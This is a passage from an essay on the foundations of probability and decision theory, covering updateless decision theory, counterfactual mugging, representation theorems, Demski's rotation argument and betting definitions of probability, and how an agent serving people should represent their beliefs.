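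But a reflective oracle is not a halting oracle, because its answers need not reveal whether a program stops. If a program runs forever without an output, the oracle may answer as if the program had output a 0 or a 1. The definition does not ensure that the class includes the hypothesis that the aliens' box is genuine. The dominance proof still produces a prior that the mixture fails to dominate, but that prior lies outside the class because the oracle cannot always distinguish a probability exactly at a threshold from one just below it.

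### Do people escape?

In both of Dai's arguments, somebody fixes a language or a prior, and a person who knows what it is then describes something outside it. This shows that for every fixed language, such a person can expect something the language leaves out. It does not show that any person can expect everything, or even that people have such expectations before anyone prompts them.

Suppose an algorithm starts with arithmetic and adds a truth predicate for its current language every day. It can eventually describe the device for each level it reaches. But the languages it will ever use form a single language when combined, and none of its daily additions is a truth predicate for that combined language. A person who understands the algorithm can supply the missing predicate. If someone gave the algorithm that predicate as an extra input, it could also continue from there as the person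 does.

Tarski's argument also applies to the person. Suppose Ann's language consists of every sentence she could come to understand with any amount of prompting, and that a device decides all of them. If Ann fully understands this description, she can also understand the question "Will the device answer 'no' to this question?", which the device cannot answer correctly. So either no such device can exist or Ann does not fully understand its description, and she seems no better off than a prior.

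Dai looked for a natural stopping point and suggested a language that contains every truth computable minds can prove. Demski objected that any truth can be the axiom of some computable logic, so this language would contain every truth anyone can state in finitely many words. He thought the more basic problem was to find the broadest set of meaningful statements, and asked whether the universal language was set theory, Saul Kripke's theory of truth (in which some sentences have no truth value), or something else. In another post, *self-referential probability theory*, he suggested that a system assigning probabilities to claims about itself might learn to move up the Tarski hierarchy.

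This resembles what people do when they meet a new idea and invent a word for it. Ordinary Bayesian updating provides no way to do it, because a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Suppose Ann first thinks of a true oracle after the box has given a thousand correct answers. She might give the new hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent and reduce all her other probabilities in proportion. But she has to decide whether that 1 per cent already takes the thousand answers into account. If it is the probability she thinks she would have given the hypothesis before the tests, she should update it on all of them.

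## Does a foundational theory of decision need human expectation at all?

On the usual view, Ann needs a probability for the oracle before she can decide whether to buy the box. A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, apparently the one who later proposed the elicitation training, took a more radical view. Dai had argued there that people can make better predictions than M, and the commenter asked why anyone would want to make predictions at all. He wrote that predictions "are not directly about value", and he saw no place for the human concept of prediction in a foundational decision theory. Dai agreed. He had argued about predictions only because Yudkowsky seemed to treat predictions of sensory experience as fundamental, and he wanted to show that the universal prior was wrong even on that assumption.

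Another participant objected that an agent can't understand the consequences of its actions without "what-if" predictions. The commenter accepted that predictions might be necessary for this but denied that consequences are always in the future. One of his examples was counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a choice has consequences in another possible world.

### Choosing a policy without updating

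Dai (2009) had used the same problem a year earlier, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, to introduce what became updateless decision theory. Dai asks what an agent's program S should output when its input X contains all the agent's memories and sensory data. The agent has preferences about how a list of other programs run. Each of these may be a whole universe that contains the agent and so calls S at some point. The output chosen for X determines what happens wherever one of these programs calls S with X, or calls something that logically must give the same answer. The agent picks the output whose results it prefers.

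In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent has $100 and sees heads. If the agent updates on this, it gives tails probability zero and keeps its money. Dai's agent instead compares the results across both cases. Paying on heads leaves it with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. So it pays after seeing heads, in order to do better in a world where the coin landed tails.

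McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for a version in which the agent chooses a complete policy f, a rule that assigns an output to every input, before it receives any:

EU(f) = the sum of m(f, E) · U(E) over all E.

Here E is one possible way for all the programs to run, U(E) is its utility, and m(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent adopts f. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the output that the best policy assigns to it.

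Ordinary forecasts reappear where they are useful. In Dai's example, an urn contains five red and five white balls, and the agent gets a logarithmic score for its forecast of each draw, which makes forecasting worthwhile. The balls can come out in 10!, or 3,628,800, orders. In 1,814,400 of these the first ball is red, and in 806,400 of those the second is red too. The policy with the best average score therefore gives a second red ball a probability of 4/9 after a first, as Bayesian updating would.

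But the theory still uses probability. The agent can't work out every logical consequence of its choice, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities m. He calls the use of expected utility here a placeholder until someone solves the problem of mathematical uncertainty. An agent that never predicts its next observation would still need something like the mathematician's 0.9 for the twin prime conjecture.

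### Weights as degrees of concern

Dai's agent also needs a way to compare what happens in different universes. If its preferences about each universe don't depend on what happens in the others, we can represent them by a weight for each universe and a utility function for events inside it. Some preferences don't meet this condition. Someone who wanted colonists to survive in at least one universe, and didn't care how many, would value their survival in one universe less if they also survived in another.

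Where the division works, the weights look like probabilities. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (Dai 2009) considers four accounts of what they mean. In the first, only one world is real, and the weights represent my beliefs about which one. In the other three, all the worlds are real, and the weights represent my beliefs about which one I am in, how real each world is, or how much I care about each.

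Dai leans towards the caring account because the weights seem arbitrary on every account, and people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values. He argues that a prior should represent total ignorance, but a universal prior contains information about the choice of reference machine. It doesn't help to say that evolution gave us a sensible prior, because we would then have to ask what prior evolution started from. This is a modest argument for the caring account, since it moves the arbitrariness into our values without reducing it. Dai notes that this adds another hard problem to those already grouped under "values".

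Caring about a world is different from wanting it to be the actual one. In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, Garrabrant gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. On the caring account, he cares nine times as much about futures with heads as about futures with tails. This means he would rather receive a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, not that he hopes for heads.

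One reader of Dai's post asked why, if the weights are a matter of taste, he shouldn't give all the weight to worlds where everything turns out as he wants. Dai replied that the reader doesn't care only about those worlds. He asked whether the reader would put all his money into lottery tickets if someone proved to him that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai argued, the reader already cares about worlds where he loses, and probably cares more about simple worlds than complicated ones. The reply shows that people don't give all the weight to worlds where they get what they want, but it gives no reason why they shouldn't.

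Garrabrant tries to leave room for error by distinguishing two kinds of belief. A terminal belief is a basic weighting, such as caring more about simple worlds. An instrumental belief is one a person holds because they think, perhaps wrongly, that it follows from their terminal beliefs. So the friend who expects Bigfoot is mistaken if he accepts Occam's razor and has misapplied it, but not if he simply cares more about worlds with Bigfoot next door. The second conclusion is hard to accept. Garrabrant also keeps ordinary probabilities for logical questions, such as what the 10,000th digit of π is.

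Updateless decision theory doesn't require the caring account. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best policy as the one that does best across all world-histories according to the agent's prior beliefs. Under this definition, the agent still has expectations but doesn't revise them before acting.

### Two ways to value the ship

The agent makes the same choices whether the weights are beliefs or degrees of concern. Suppose it must decide whether to load seeds onto the departing colony ship or keep them on Earth. Seeds on the ship would do 6 units of good in program A, where the ship persists beyond the horizon, and none in program B, where it vanishes. Seeds kept on Earth would do 2 units in either program.

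| | At the start | A's weight doubled | Values in A doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A : weight of B | 1 : 3 | 2 : 3 | 1 : 3 |
| Value in A if loaded / kept | 6 / 2 | 6 / 2 | 12 / 4 |
| Value in B if loaded / kept | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Weighted total if loaded | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Weighted total if kept | 8 | 10 | 10 |

At the start the agent keeps the seeds. Either change makes it load them, and the totals are the same in both cases. If we read the weights as beliefs, one agent thinks the ship persists with probability 2/5, and the other thinks so with probability 1/4 but has twice as much at stake if it does. In general, we can multiply a world's weight by any positive number and divide all the values in that world by the same number without changing any choice. New evidence doesn't make the two agents choose differently either, because it multiplies both agents' weights for a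 given world by the same factor.

Paying the agents for accurate forecasts wouldn't reveal the difference. Suppose each receives a logarithmic score for its stated probability of A, as in the urn example. The second agent gives A a weight of 1/4 but cares twice as much about payments there, so it does best by stating 2/5. Choices do reveal how much a unit of good in A counts against a unit of good in B, which is 2 to 3 for both agents.

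### What the representation theorems assume

Even so, decision theorists have usually derived probabilities from choices. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran describes the orthodox view, which he finds in Leonard Savage (1954) and Richard Jeffrey (1965). This view takes preferences as fundamental and uses a representation theorem to show that if preferences satisfy certain axioms, some probability function and utility function together represent them. Easwaran explores an alternative but doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view.

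In Savage's theory, an agent chooses between acts, and each act leads to some consequence in every possible state of the world. The theorem gives a unique probability function, assuming that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Suppose we ask both seed-loading agents whether they would prefer a happy planet to appear if A is true or if B is true. Each gives the planet in A two thirds the weight of the planet in B, so Savage's method assigns both of them a probability of 2/5 for A. This is correct for the first agent but wrong for the second if its belief really is 1/4, because the planet does not have the same value to it in both worlds. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* makes the general point that such theorems may yield a unique probability function without guaranteeing that it measures the agent's confidence.

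In Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms, the agent has preferences between events, and its own actions are events too. The theory does not separate states from consequences. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) note that Bolker's axioms guarantee that the ratio of two measures, Q/P, can represent the agent's preferences. P is the event's probability and Q is that probability multiplied by the event's expected utility, so Q/P is the expected utility given that the event happens.

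In *Probability is Real and Value is Complex*, Demski draws each event as an arrow with P as its horizontal part and Q as its vertical part. The agent prefers events with steeper arrows. If we rotate all the arrows by the same angle and none passes the vertical, their order stays the same. The rotation therefore changes the agent's probabilities and utilities but not its preferences.

In his example, an agent can take a left path or a right path. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. Suppose that all four combinations of path and world are equally probable. A rotation by 30 degrees replaces P with P · cos 30° − Q · sin 30° and Q with P · sin 30° + Q · cos 30°, which gives these results:

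| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Left World if the agent goes left | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Probability of Left World if it goes right | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Expected utility of going left | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Expected utility of going right | −0.25 | 0.29 |

The agent goes left in both versions. But in the second, the path the agent takes is evidence about which world it is in, although nothing in the story connects the path to the world. Demski admits this is weird. He knows that Savage's axioms rule out such rotations, but he considers that cheating.

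Several readers were unconvinced. One argued that if we start with only preferences, we have no reason to call one of the two measures "probability". Another preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from conditions on coherent belief before he introduced utility. These objections seem to me to limit what the rotation proves. The rotation shows that preferences between events don't determine an agent's probabilities, which is a problem for anyone who defines probability by preference. But someone who thinks beliefs exist independently of preferences can say that only one version in the table describes the agent's beliefs.

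### Matolcsi on priors and bets

Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, looks for a definition of probability and finds none that works in general. He has four objections to defining it by Solomonoff induction:

- It assumes that a program produces everything we observe.
- It depends on the choice of reference machine.
- It has to describe the observer's place in the universe as well as the universe's laws.
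- Simulators could manipulate its forecasts.

He thinks a different formalism may solve the third problem, but that the other three affect every formal prior he can think of.

He then tries defining a probability by the odds at which he would bet either way. Money is a poor prize, since ten dollars paid only if there is hyperinflation would buy very little. Pleasant experiences, such as eating chocolate, fail for another reason, which he illustrates with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. The problem is to determine how probable she should think heads is when she wakes.

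If she bets money at every waking, the break-even probability is 1/3. She wins $2 once after heads and loses $1 twice after tails. Now let her choose at each waking between chocolate if the coin landed heads and chocolate with some fixed probability p. If two identical, forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, she is again indifferent at 1/3. If they are worth no more than one, she compares her chances of getting any chocolate at all, and is indifferent when

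1/2 = p/2 + (1 − (1 − p)²)/2,

which gives p of about 0.382. Her "probability" of heads therefore depends on how she values repeated experiences.

The best prize Matolcsi finds for a hypothetical bet is a happy planet that appears far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. Nobody has to observe the outcome of such a bet, so it could give meaning to the physicist's 0.7 for the ship's engines. But the bet fails for "are we in a simulation?", because it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation. Matolcsi therefore keeps probabilities for mundane questions such as rain and hyperinflation, where he assumes a materialistic world and no simulation. For more exotic questions, he asks which bet or action is at issue.

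Critics replied that his case counts against particular frameworks, not against probability. One pointed out that most Bayesians would also reject an absurd prior and try to repair it within their own framework. Another argued that when we wonder about Bigfoot, we are guessing whether he is in the room, not what probability Solomonoff induction would assign. Suppose a sequence has followed the binary digits of π for a thousand places. A person who can't calculate the next digit may reasonably say 50:50, although an ideal predictor would be almost certain of it. Defining our probabilities as guesses about the ideal predictor's answer would also be circular, because those guesses would themselves need probabilities.

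The betting definition also assumes there is always exactly one set of odds at which a person is indifferent. A third critic objected that this excludes, without argument, imprecise probabilities such as "between 0.2 and 0.4". He also rejected the idea that probabilities measure how much a person cares about different possible worlds. He expects the sun to rise because he accepts the norms behind induction, not because he cares more about worlds with sunrises. Accepting those norms and caring more about some worlds are different, even if neither has an objective basis.

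These replies are persuasive against the claim that probability has no meaning outside mundane questions. A concept can be useful without a general definition, and Matolcsi's examples mainly show that bets measure what people value as well as what they believe. His practical advice to ask which action is at issue still holds, since doing so often clarifies a confusing question.

### What an agent that serves people has to represent

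People usually give an agent instructions in terms of what they expect. They ask it to close the flood gates if a storm is likely, or to tell the families that the engines are sound only if it is confident. They also ask it how likely something is. Both agents in the seed example load the seeds, but if a colonist's mother asks how likely the ship is to persist, one may answer 2/5 and the other 1/4. That difference matters to her if she has to make her own plans, even though the agents' choices about the seeds are equally good guides to action.

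Values involve expectations too. A patient's consent to an operation depends on the risk she believed she was taking, so an agent that respects consent has to know what she believed. In Dai's theory this is part of the open problem of how to translate human preferences faithfully into preferences about programs. One commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* explains that this is hard because people can use their preferences but cannot state them in full, so programmers can't simply enter them into a machine.

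A defender of the original claim can accept all this. Expectations would then be one of the things an agent can have preferences about, like diamonds, and a foundational theory of decision need not mention either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but whoever builds the agent still has to give it a language that can describe what people expect.

Suppose the physicist tells the agent, "Load the seeds if I think the engines have at least a 0.6 chance of working in fifty years." The agent needs the sentence W, "the engines still work fifty years after contact ends". It also needs sentences such as "the physicist gives W a probability of at least 0.6", which can be true in a world where the engines fail. The agent can follow the instruction whatever weight it gives to W itself.

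The agent can't represent a person's beliefs just by giving her a set of weights on possible worlds, because no such weights produce a probability like the mathematician's 0.9 for the twin prime conjecture. Her beliefs may also break the rules of probability, for example if she gives 0.7 to W and 0.4 to "not W". The agent has to record both numbers as facts about her without adopting them as its own. Often she will have no number, only the opinion that one thing is more likely than another, and she may later form opinions using concepts that the agent's language does not yet contain.

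The instruction is also ambiguous. The physicist may mean her present opinion, or the one she would have after hearing everything the agent knows about the engines. In the second case, the agent must represent how she would revise her beliefs. If some of those beliefs are really degrees of concern, as Garrabrant suggests, the agent should correct only the instrumental ones. But she may not be able to tell it which are instrumental and which are terminal.
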